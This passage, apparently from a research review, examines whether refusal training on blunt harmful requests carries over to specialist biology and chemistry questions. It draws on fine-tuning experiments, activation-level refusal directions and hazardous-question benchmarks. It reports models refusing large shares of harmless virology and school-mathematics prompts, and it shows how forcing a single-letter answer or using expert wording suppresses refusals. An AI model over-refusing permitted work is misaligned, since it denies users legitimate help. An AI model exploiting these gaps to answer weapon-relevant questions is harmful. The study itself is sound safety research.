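A model that learns to refuse one subject may also refuse others. Bianchi and colleagues found weak evidence of this. As they added more safety examples, the model refused more instructions to justify physically dangerous advice, even though these instructions came from a different source than the safety examples. But the instructions were in everyday language, and a reply was counted as a refusal if it began with "No" or an apology.

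In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of whether refusals carry over between topics. They wanted a model that would refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. They instructed Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts and used a guard model to check that it had. They then trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,400 of these refusals, with no helpful examples.

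After four passes through the data, the refusal rate on 6,000 test prompts about politics rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which are general tests unrelated to the training topic, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Taken alone, these results look like almost perfect carry-over from politics to every other kind of harm.

The same model refused 185 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (74%), up from 2%. Much of the apparent carry-over could therefore be a general tendency to refuse, and López-Ávila and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

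The refusals seem to have been at least partly selective. If training had made the model refuse a random 74% of all requests, the rate of unsafe answers would have fallen from 26.26% to about 6.8% (26.26% × 0.26). The measured rate was far lower, so the model must have refused harmful requests more often than the harmless XSTest prompts. It may have been responding partly to harm, but the harmful prompts may also have contained stronger surface cues than the harmless ones. The two rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

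ThinkSafe, an earlier method, trained the same model on general harmful prompts. According to figures quoted by López-Ávila and colleagues, the resulting model gave unsafe answers about 5.6% of the time on average across the same three tests, but refused only 1.2% of XSTest prompts. The politics-only model had a lower unsafe-answer rate, but hardly anyone would want to use it. The test settings appear similar, though López-Ávila and colleagues could not confirm that they were identical.

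The results from adding harmless examples are more informative. With borrowed answers to harmless prompts in the training mixture, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2%. It fell to 5.2% when Qwen's own answers replaced the borrowed ones. The paper describes the accompanying rise in unsafe answers as modest. If so, some of the carry-over remained after most of the needless refusals had gone, which is the best evidence here that refusals learned on one topic can carry over to another. However, the experiment covered only blunt test prompts and a single small model.

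Another remedy was to add 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This reduced over-refusal, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect on safety. According to the main text, unsafe answers became less common than with refusals alone, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero. It is therefore unclear whether such prompts improve safety or reduce it.

Finally, they paired harmful political requests with harmless ones on the same subject and tested the model on 1,539 new requests of each kind. When the training data had no harmless requests from such pairs, the model refused 91.9% of the harmful requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones. With about 5,000 of them in the training data, it refused 87.7% of the harmful requests and 4.2% of the harmless ones. A model can learn a fairly fine distinction within a topic if its training data includes both harmful and harmless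 requests. To do the same for virology, a developer would need people who can write both kinds of request and tell them apart.

### Training on specialist questions

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) came closer to expert-level hazards in *Mark, Don't Erase* because they trained on specialist biology. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge that could contribute to weapons. For a harmless comparison, they used 166 virology questions from MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge.

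As a baseline, they used ordinary refusal training, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 7,089 harmless examples and 500 refusals of technical biology questions, which a language model had written from papers in WMDP's own source material. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 1.9%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model must have been declining to choose an answer. A few hundred specialist examples were enough to teach the model to refuse specialist questions.

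But the model also refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. The harmless part of its training mixture consisted of general chat, common-sense questions and grade-school science, with no research-level biology. Specialist vocabulary therefore appeared almost entirely in the questions the model was trained to refuse, which suggests that it became a surface cue for refusal. Blunt data has the opposite problem, because its harmful examples lack specialist vocabulary.

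Lee and colleagues propose Token Inoculation. They first continue the model's pretraining on specialist biology text, with a special marker in front of sentences that a scoring rule rates as hazardous. They then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The provider never inserts the marker for ordinary users, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions by default. The idea is that a model will refuse more precisely if it has learned what the dangerous answer would be.

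On the multiple-choice tests, this method reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 17.9%, and the model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions instead of 97. Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, with one training run for each method. The next table gives the results. A reply to a WMDP-Bio question counts as containing usable hazardous detail if at least one of three grading models found specifics in it, such as procedures or quantities.

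| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP-Bio questions refused | Replies with usable hazardous detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

The method gives up some safety for a large reduction in needless refusals. Lee and colleagues measure how well a model tells the two sets apart with

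selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both sets equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. By this formula, the open-ended results give about 0.49 for ordinary refusal training and 0.66 for Token Inoculation. This is an improvement, but the Token Inoculation model still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions.

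Lee and colleagues then tested whether knowledge of the hazard caused the improvement. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%, keeping the refusals and the harmless data the same. Across 24 runs, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge were also more selective, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing models would be, because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves. It supports the concern that a model can't reliably refuse a specialist hazard it does not understand.

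The scoring rule marks sentences as hazardous based on their similarity to lists of keywords, so it partly measures wording. The results of ordinary refusal training also varied widely. Its combined score for safety and usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.42 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the number of refusals, 97, could have been quite different in another run. The method also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, so it relies on attackers having no access to the weights.

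The larger limitation for the question of carry-over is that the training data included refusals of technical biology questions before the model was tested on WMDP-Bio. *Mark, Don't Erase* therefore shows that specialist refusal data can produce specialist refusals, and how much this worsens the model's responses to ordinary virology questions, but it can't show whether training only on refusals of blunt harmful requests would have produced any specialist refusals.

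### Models with published recipes

Models with published training data would be good candidates for the missing experiment. One is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Safety Pretraining*. Its refusal dataset, RefuseWeb, consists of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which an assistant politely declines and explains why. The listed categories include harassment, malware, hacking, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. Biological and chemical weapons are not on the list, although some examples about them could fall under physical harm.

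The full SafeLM recipe reduced successful attacks on general safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%, with a modest increase in over-refusal. That drop can't be attributed to RefuseWeb alone, because Maini and colleagues also filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, rewrote some of it as educational material, and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could avoid producing such text. A model this small may also know too little virology for its answers to expert questions to be informative.

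The Allen Institute for AI's open model family has come closer to a specialist test. *Olmo 3* (2025) used six safety benchmarks during development, taken from the institute's earlier OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 projects. They cover harmful requests, disguised requests and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but none is built around specialist questions. For the final check, the developers added four tests they had not used during development, including WMDP.

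The WMDP scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and the models compared with it are error rates, so a wrong answer counts as a safe one. A model that knew no biology and guessed at random would score about 75. These models score between 34.9 and 55.9, so by this measure they all look less safe than a model that guesses at random. The scores mostly reflect what the models know, and they do not separate refusals from mistakes. Anyone could rerun the released models and count the two separately, but a limited search found no published result of that kind for Olmo or Tülu.

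In a specialist test at OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues gave experimental and production models 620 biology prompts for which a fully detailed answer could be highly useful for causing harm. They found that training on safe-completions could make answers more helpful without making them less safe. However, the experiment compared training methods, and OpenAI has not released the refusal data, so outsiders can't tell whether this kind of question was new to the models or had appeared in their training.

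## Evidence from inside the model: what triggers a refusal

Training experiments judge what a model has learned by its answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look for what triggers a refusal in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. These studies therefore use open models that, like those in the training experiments, are much less capable than frontier models. The models covered here have between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

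### Reading a refusal signal

A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and prompts that the model treats alike tend to have activations that are close together.

To find a refusal signal, researchers run many prompts through the model, sort them by whether the model refused, and average the activations at one layer:

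refusal direction = mean activation of refused prompts − mean activation of answered prompts

For a new prompt, they measure the cosine of the angle between its activation and this direction. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The higher the cosine, the more the prompt resembles those the model refuses.

A direction found this way could be a by-product of refusing rather than part of the cause, so researchers also add it to the activations of harmless prompts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that adding it at the most effective layer of Llama-3-8B made the model refuse every harmless instruction. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but it could represent danger, the decision to refuse, or both, because most refused prompts are also harmful.

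### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading the activations of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at two points in the prompt. The first was the last token of the user's instruction. The second was the last of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the instruction to close the message and open the model's turn.

The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, when they refused harmless prompts or answered harmful ones. At the end of the instruction, a model's internal representations of these prompts mostly grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. By the last fixed token, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. So a model can refuse a harmless question that it still represents internally as harmless.

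To test cause and effect, the researchers then appended a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "No". Adding the harm direction, which they had computed at the end of the instruction, pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A greater inclination to refuse would not explain the shift to "Certainly", so the harm direction must affect something closer to the model's judgement of the request.

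This matters for carry-over because a model that answers an expert-level query may have recognised the hazard without that recognition triggering a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. That would help refusals carry over, since one refusal mechanism could serve many hazards, but only if recognising each new hazard triggers it.

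Other work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports the same structure in five model families. The largest retest, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), studied 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The test uses prompts that one of two models refuses and the other answers. A harm score that depends only on the request cannot indicate which model refused. The statistic is 0 for such a score and rises the better each model's score predicts its own refusals. The harm reading at the end of the instruction scored 0.04, and the same kind of reading just before the reply scored 0.23. For comparison, each model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45. The early reading is therefore nearly independent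 of the model's decision, while the later one is partly related to it.

But a harm signal that is independent of refusal can still depend on wording. Zhao and colleagues computed their harm direction from public sets such as AdvBench, whose blunt requests differ from ordinary instructions in vocabulary as well as danger. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 2,248 prompts whose wording is misleading, such as harmful requests embedded in a legitimate-sounding argument and harmless ones with a violent word added. They measured how often a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

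Zhao and colleagues' method scored 65% when trained on 2,000 examples of each kind. A classifier using only words and word pairs scored 75% with the same examples. A better activation-based classifier reached 81%, but so did a classifier using a general-purpose text embedding. Every activation-based classifier had been almost perfect on prompts like those in the training data. For the most part, then, the harm signal in these models contained no more information than a separate program could learn from the text alone.

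One exception is relevant to professional framing. When harmful requests came with an argument meant to make them seem legitimate, the better activation reader beat a comparable text classifier by 11 percentage points, and it had an advantage in all 15 models. The models' activations seem to carry some information about harm even when the request has a respectable purpose and the model answers it. But the underlying requests came from general test sets, so the result may not hold for a virologist's question.

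*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how much of a model's knowledge feeds into its refusals, following the Allen Institute's OLMo-3-7B through its training. Directions that distinguish moral from neutral text formed during pretraining and survived later training fairly well, with a cosine of 0.757 between the directions before and after. Later training built most of the refusal direction, which had only a weak forerunner in the pretrained model, with a cosine of 0.155.

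For each of 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson then copied part of the moral content from one request's activations into the other's. Copying a larger part shifted the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once it matched that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content.

This complicates the argument that refusals should carry over because pretraining has already taught the model about harm. The model may have that knowledge, but its refusals may depend on only a narrow part of it. However, the experiment measured moral content with stories, fables and ethical scenarios, so it provides little evidence about knowledge of laboratory hazards. The finding may also be specific to OLMo. In a less decisive comparison, refusals in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broad moral content, and the result for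 Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

### The same expert questions in two formats

Most of these studies used everyday requests, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used specialist questions. It drew on all 3,668 items in WMDP (1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security). Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each received every question with its four answer options, then again without them. The researchers reworded the 830 questions that made no sense without their options.

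For the open version, they sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched the replies for refusal phrases. For multiple choice, they took the most likely next token and counted it as a refusal if it was anything other than A, B, C or D.

Refusals in multiple choice were close to zero, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended replies. Llama also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions it never refused. It had the knowledge in both cases, and whether it refused depended on the format. Refusal was measured differently in the two formats, but that can't explain the gap, because the typical opening word of a refusal had a probability below 1% in multiple choice on the questions Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended.

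Refusals were also uncommon in the open format. Based on the study's counts, Llama refused about 10% of the time (3,713 of 36,680 replies) and Qwen about 1.3% (375 of 29,344). Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, the previous release, refused 96% of AdvBench's blunt requests. This contrast is consistent with refusals carrying over poorly to specialist questions, but it is not a fair test, because WMDP's questions do not ask for help making a weapon and a model could reasonably answer many of them. The open prompt also told the models to answer as accurately as possible, which may have discouraged refusals.

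Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the cause with a tuned lens, which estimates what a model would write next if it stopped at a given layer. With an open question, the probability of a refusal rose gradually in Llama from about layer 11. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal didn't build up. Qwen showed the same contrast in later layers.

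They also computed a refusal direction from BeaverTails prompts and measured how closely Llama's activations at layer 11 matched it.

| Prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions mostly refused when open, asked as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions asked openly | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

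The hazardous multiple-choice questions look almost harmless by this measure. Llama refused the open questions most of the time, yet they also sit much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones. Expert questions may produce a weaker refusal signal than blunt ones, or a direction computed from BeaverTails may capture refusals of specialist questions badly, a mismatch that Epifantsev and colleagues mention as a limitation.

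They propose that answering and refusing compete, and that the model settles on a letter before a refusal can form. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and that of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling ten other heads from the same layers changed little. The Llama result supports the idea of competition, but disabling the top ten heads restored only a small part of the missing refusals in Llama and none in Qwen.

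On questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form, the probability of a refusal was still about 50% when the four answer options were included without an instruction to reply with only a letter. Adding that instruction reduced the probability to about 5%. The drop therefore came from the instruction, not the options themselves, and the result held across three wordings.

A model that learned to refuse by opening its reply with an apology may not have learned how to refuse when the reply must be a single letter. If so, a new request can differ from the refusal data in answer format as well as in vocabulary and topic. But Lee and colleagues' model, trained on refusals of technical biology questions, also declined multiple-choice ones, so a change of format doesn't always prevent refusal.

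A multiple-choice WMDP score is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model would refuse the same question asked openly. This holds for models of any size, because the format never properly tests refusal. This work doesn't show whether answering with a letter and refusing compete in the same way inside a frontier model, and the differences between two models of similar size are a reason not to assume they do.

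### Harmless wording that comes to trigger refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to associate refusal with the whole of a harmful prompt, including its harmless parts. In a training prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, those parts include the mentions of an office, a cabinet and documents. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls them "refusal triggers" and measures how strongly they come to cause refusals.

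The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt so that only its harmless content remained. The filing-cabinet prompt became a question about retrieving documents legally and securely. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. They then made three more versions of each, every one further from the original than the last, and tested them on an "uncensored" Llama-3-8B that rarely refused before training.

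| Harmless rewrite of a training prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training, refusals weighted 20% | Refused after training on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column is not very informative, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse everything. The middle column is better evidence, because that model was also trained on harmless examples. It still refused most of the close rewrites and fewer of the distant ones. Changing the words while keeping the content made almost no difference, so the model had not simply memorised phrases. It seems to have associated refusal with the situations the harmful prompts described.

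The study found a similar result in the model's activations. After refusal training, the harmless questions that Llama-2-7B refused were closer to the triggers in activation space than the harmless questions it answered. This result is a correlation, and the study identified refusals by keywords, but it is consistent with the table.

The researchers paired the triggers with helpful answers and used them as the harmless examples in retraining. Using 248 of these in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions lowered the Llama model's refusal rate from 95.8% to 1.0% on school mathematics and from 99.9% to 59.2% on a set of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals. It also raised the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that got harmful answers from 1.4% to 8.0%. A model that refuses 95.8% of school mathematics is a very weak baseline, however, so the improvement looks larger than it would against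 a stronger one. The researchers also claim that over-refusal fell below its level before training, but their own results show it above that level on all five tests of this model.

Harmless examples worked best when they were similar to the harmful prompts. Using less similar rewrites raised refusals of general harmless questions from 21.1% to 54–61%. López-Ávila and colleagues also got their finest distinctions from harmful and harmless requests on the same subject.

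These experiments show that harmless content can be enough to cause a refusal. Whether such content is necessary matters more for expert-level queries, because a model might recognise the danger in a hazardous question and refuse it even without a familiar trigger. The study did not test such questions. It also used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a small amount of refusal data. A frontier developer that trains on far more varied examples might produce a model with fewer accidental associations of this kind.

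### A detector of biology or of danger?

If a whole subject can trigger refusals, a model might learn to refuse questions just because they are about biology. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) is a preliminary study of this possibility that one person built over a weekend, with 75 main prompts and five small models.

DeLeeuw used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features that are easier to interpret, to find features associated with refusal. In a follow-up with 100 prompts at each hazard level, these features were active on 82 harmless biology prompts that Google's Gemma 2 2B still answered. DeLeeuw suggests that the features may respond to biology in general rather than to danger.

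The other counts in the follow-up make that hard to judge, because the refusal features were active in nearly every case where the model answered (82 of 84 harmless prompts, all 76 dual-use prompts and all 33 hazardous ones). Since all the prompts were about biology, the features may respond to biology, to technical language, or to almost any text. DeLeeuw selected the features statistically and found that many of the top ones correspond to generic technical or policy vocabulary.

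Another result suggests that refusals depend more on how taboo a topic is than on how dangerous it is. Gemma 2 refused between 25% and 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms but none of the main set's hazardous biology prompts. Each psilocybin figure is based on only three or four prompts. The zero also depended on how DeLeeuw had written the main set, since many of its prompts only named a type of question. When the follow-up wrote the questions out in full, the model refused 67% of the hazardous ones. The report also gives 65 refusals for Gemma 4 in one place and 16 in another, without explaining the difference. Its ideas are worth testing on a larger scale, but its numbers are weak evidence.

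### Models that reason before they answer

Frontier models differ from most of these test models in how they answer as well as in size. They often write out a chain of thought first, so the decision to refuse may not be complete when the prompt ends. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open reasoning models with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers from each chain.

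For many prompts, the answers varied between chains of thought but agreed closely within each one, so the prompt alone did not determine the answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was written.

The models also differed in how early the chain determined whether they refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined prompts where the chain made the most difference. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome, and sometimes the first sentence alone did. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about a written safety policy, the outcome emerged more gradually.

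GPT-OSS-20B is probably the closest of these models to OpenAI's commercial ones in how it learned to refuse. In a model like this, a measurement taken at the end of the prompt can miss much of the decision to refuse or comply. While reasoning, the model may also work out what a technical question could be used for and refuse an expert-level query that contains no trigger. The same reasoning could lead it to accept a professional explanation it would otherwise have ignored.

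## Benchmarks of specialist hazardous questions

The studies of model internals mostly used everyday requests and small open models. Benchmarks of specialist questions test the commercial systems that people use, with prompts that contain disease names, chemical formulas or laboratory detail. They are the most direct measure of how often those systems refuse such questions. It is harder to establish why a system refused, because providers do not disclose their refusal training data and also apply separate filters.

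### From blunt requests to technical terms

For *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,000 harmful prompts, 500 in each of six subjects: biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They took hazardous terms from official lists, such as schedules of controlled drugs and classifications of infectious diseases, and added technical synonyms. They put the terms into request templates, some from AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the prompts so that a layperson would see nothing alarming but an expert would recognise the harm.

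The score is a violation rate, the share of prompts that draw a reply a judging model labels as against policy. Jiang and colleagues report that a model such as GPT-4.1 can score as low as 0 on AdvBench's blunt requests, but that GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% on SoSBench. The table shows five of the 26 general-purpose models they tested.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
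| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 5.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 34.2% | 63.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 84.9% |

All five models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so these rates describe an earlier generation. (The paper's conclusion gives 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1, which conflicts with its own table.)

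The benchmark's prompts are less specialist than its name suggests. When GPT-4.1 rated how hard they were to understand, 28.0% named the hazard in plain language and 62.2% used technical terms or formulas. By that rating, only the remaining 9.8%, where recognising the hazard took professional knowledge, are expert-level queries in the strict sense. GPT-4.1's jump from 0 to 50.3% is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that refusals learned from blunt requests don't carry over to specialist ones.

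Many of the prompts also ask for something other than technical help. Requests to write harmful material are the largest group, at 37.1%. One biology prompt asks for a guide that promotes home remedies over medical treatment for an infectious disease. A model that complies produces health misinformation, which is a real failure but a different one from helping someone make a weapon.

### What the judge and the choice of prompts contribute

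LlamaGuard, a small safety classifier, scored the AdvBench replies, while GPT-5 scored the SoSBench replies using a detailed written policy. Under that policy, a reply can count as a violation for going along with a harmful premise even if it contains no instructions.

The change of judge probably explains only part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues labelled a sample of SoSBench replies by hand. GPT-5's verdicts matched their labels 85.2% of the time, and LlamaGuard's matched 84.9% of the time. A judge that is wrong about 15% of the time can misstate the share of unsafe replies by at most about 15 percentage points, far short of 50. But that limit applies only to the hand-labelled sample, and either judge might do worse on GPT-4.1's replies alone.

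Judging errors matter more when two models have similar scores. A five-point difference could come from the judge misreading one model's style more often than the other's, even though with 3,000 prompts the random error in each overall score is only about one percentage point.

The judge also read any reasoning that a model displayed. DeepSeek-R1 shows its chain of thought and OpenAI's o3 hides it, so of these two, only DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could count against it. Reasoning models could also use up to 5,120 tokens, compared with 512 for the others, which gave them more room to write something harmful. Neither disadvantage guaranteed a high rate, since Claude Sonnet 4 also displayed its reasoning and had the lowest rate of any model.

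The choice of prompts may matter more than the judge. Jiang and colleagues had three small models answer each candidate prompt and dropped any prompt that got no harmful reply. They also favoured prompts that more of the small models had answered. They reasoned that if no weak model answers a prompt, stronger models would refuse it or be unable to answer it. AdvBench prompts were not screened this way.

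A made-up example shows how much this selection can raise a model's measured answer rate. Suppose a pool contains 300 prompts that models tend to answer and 700 that they tend to refuse. A small model answers 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, while a larger model answers 70% and 5%. On the whole pool, the larger model answers 245 prompts, or 24.5%. Keeping only the prompts that the small model answered leaves 240 of the first kind and 70 of the second. If the larger model answers each kind at the same rate as before, it answers about 172 of these 310 prompts, or 55%, which is more than double its rate on the whole pool.

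Screening like this makes the comparison with AdvBench unfair, but it affects comparisons between models on SoSBench less. The three small models used for screening came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so the remaining questions may be especially difficult for larger models from those families. Yet Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose families were not used in the screening, also had high violation rates, at 84.0% and 79.8%.

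Comparing subjects within one model avoids the change of judge. GPT-4.1's violation rate was lowest in chemistry, at 31.4%, compared with 85.0% in pharmacology. Chemistry is also the subject closest to familiar blunt requests, because its prompts are largely about explosives and Jiang and colleagues found the AdvBench templates for them by searching for words such as "bomb". The pattern is consistent with refusals carrying over more easily from plain names to technical names than from one subject to another, but it isn't strong evidence for this. Questions about drugs that also have medical uses may look less clearly harmful than questions about explosives, and chemistry was Claude Sonnet 4's worst subject.

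Specialist knowledge alone did not produce refusals. BioMistral-7B, a model adapted to biomedicine, had a violation rate of 91.5%, higher than any general-purpose model in the main comparison. Jiang and colleagues suggest that further training on specialist text can weaken earlier safety training, and that developers of such models often add too little afterwards.

### Questions written by biologists

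Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER in a way that avoids some of these problems. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand, and experts decided which to keep through three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- **Catastrophe avoidance** (249 prompts): narrow, highest-risk topics that models should refuse to discuss with any general user.
- **Biomedical dual-use research** (149 prompts): material that models should withhold from the public but could give to verified scientists.
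- **Related biology** (144 prompts): harmless questions, some of them close to the hazardous topics, that models should always answer.

The researchers tested 52 models between April and July 2026, asking each question ten times. They counted a reply as a refusal if the provider's interface returned a refusal code or if most of a panel of three grading models judged that it lacked the requested content. The panel was unanimous on about 96% of the replies it graded.

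Refusal rates on the two hazardous sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high rate doesn't show that refusals carried over from blunt requests, because Anthropic may have trained its models on very similar questions, and BioTIER's headline rate counts blocks by provider filters as well as model refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%.

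Every model refused some of the hazardous prompts, but only 10 of the 398 were refused by all 52 models in at least seven of the ten runs, and only four were refused by all models in every run. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398.

According to the paper's appendix, seven of the ten prompts concern a pathogen or toxin on an official control list, compared with 174 of the 398 hazardous prompts (44%). The least cautious models could be responding to a surface cue, such as the name of a notorious pathogen. But almost all of the ten prompts also came from the highest-risk set, and with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance.

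The models also often failed to refuse prompts on one theme in the catastrophe-avoidance set. 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts on this theme, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six. The theme makes up 3% of the hazardous prompts but 42–45% of those that the four strictest models answered. Marshall and colleagues withhold its name for safety reasons.

A general weakness with technical language does not easily explain why models that refuse nearly everything else would answer questions on one theme. It seems more likely that refusal training and filters missed that subject, and that refusals of neighbouring subjects did not extend to it. Alternatively, developers may have considered the theme and judged it safe to discuss. The models would then be following their training, and the disagreement would be between the developers and the biologists who wrote the benchmark.

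### What BioTIER leaves open about expertise

BioTIER's prompts range from a single plain sentence to several paragraphs of experimental background, and from openly stated requests to indirect ones. Google's Gemini models rated each prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the presumed skill of the person asking. But Marshall and colleagues do not publish refusal rates by directness, detail or skill, so BioTIER gives less direct evidence than it could on whether refusals learned from blunt requests carry over to expert-level questions.

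The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the 52 models differ. The first component accounts for 61% of the variation and reflects how often a model refuses. The second accounts for 10% and reflects which prompts it refuses. A prompt's weight on the second component correlates with how practical or conceptual it is (r = 0.36), which the researchers connect to Anthropic's models refusing conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do. The correlations with detail (−0.09) and skill (−0.06) are close to zero. None of these correlations measures how refusal rates vary with a prompt's practicality, detail or skill.

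Models can refuse expert and novice questions at different rates even when the correlation with skill is near zero. For example, if every model refused 90% of novice questions and 40% of expert ones, expertise would have a large effect on refusal. An analysis of the differences between models would miss this effect because it would be the same in every model.

Even a proper breakdown would need careful interpretation, because the hazardous prompts tend to be longer, more detailed and more practical than the harmless ones, and within the hazardous sets a more expert question may also be more dangerous. Separating the effect of wording from that of danger requires matched prompts like those Uppaal and colleagues wrote.

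### Harmless questions that contain hazardous names

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such matching, with 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones in 12 disciplines. Language models generated the hazardous questions from regulated substances and documented incidents, and people then checked them. Each harmless question reuses the alarming terms of a hazardous one but asks about defence, detection or emergency treatment. A model that reacts only to the terms would refuse both kinds equally often.

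The next table shows six models that both benchmarks tested. The Gemini figure for BioTIER comes from the first of two runs.

| Model | BioTIER, hazardous refused | SciHazard, hazardous refused | SciHazard, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 59.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| o3 | 73.1% | 82.2% | 16.8% |
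| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 58.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% | 61.2% | 8.8% |

Four of the 19 standard language models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused a larger share of the harmless questions than of the hazardous ones. This is hard to reconcile with refusals that depend on how dangerous a request is, but it fits a model, or a filter around it, that responds to the names of dangerous things. However, o3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were given questions with the same alarming terms and refused far more of the hazardous questions than the harmless ones.

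Some questions in the hazardous set may deserve an answer, which weakens the comparison. Li and colleagues rate severity on five levels and report balanced coverage of all five, but the lowest level in their rubric includes questions with a purely defensive purpose. The set also covers law, economics and sociology, where a model may have no reason to treat a question as dangerous.

How strict a model looks can depend on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on BioTIER but refused a smaller share of SciHazard's hazardous questions than o3 did. Different subject matter accounts for some of this, and the rules for counting refusals probably account for more. SciHazard first searches a reply for stock phrases, such as an apology, and counts a reply without one as an answer. BioTIER counts a purely general reply as a refusal.

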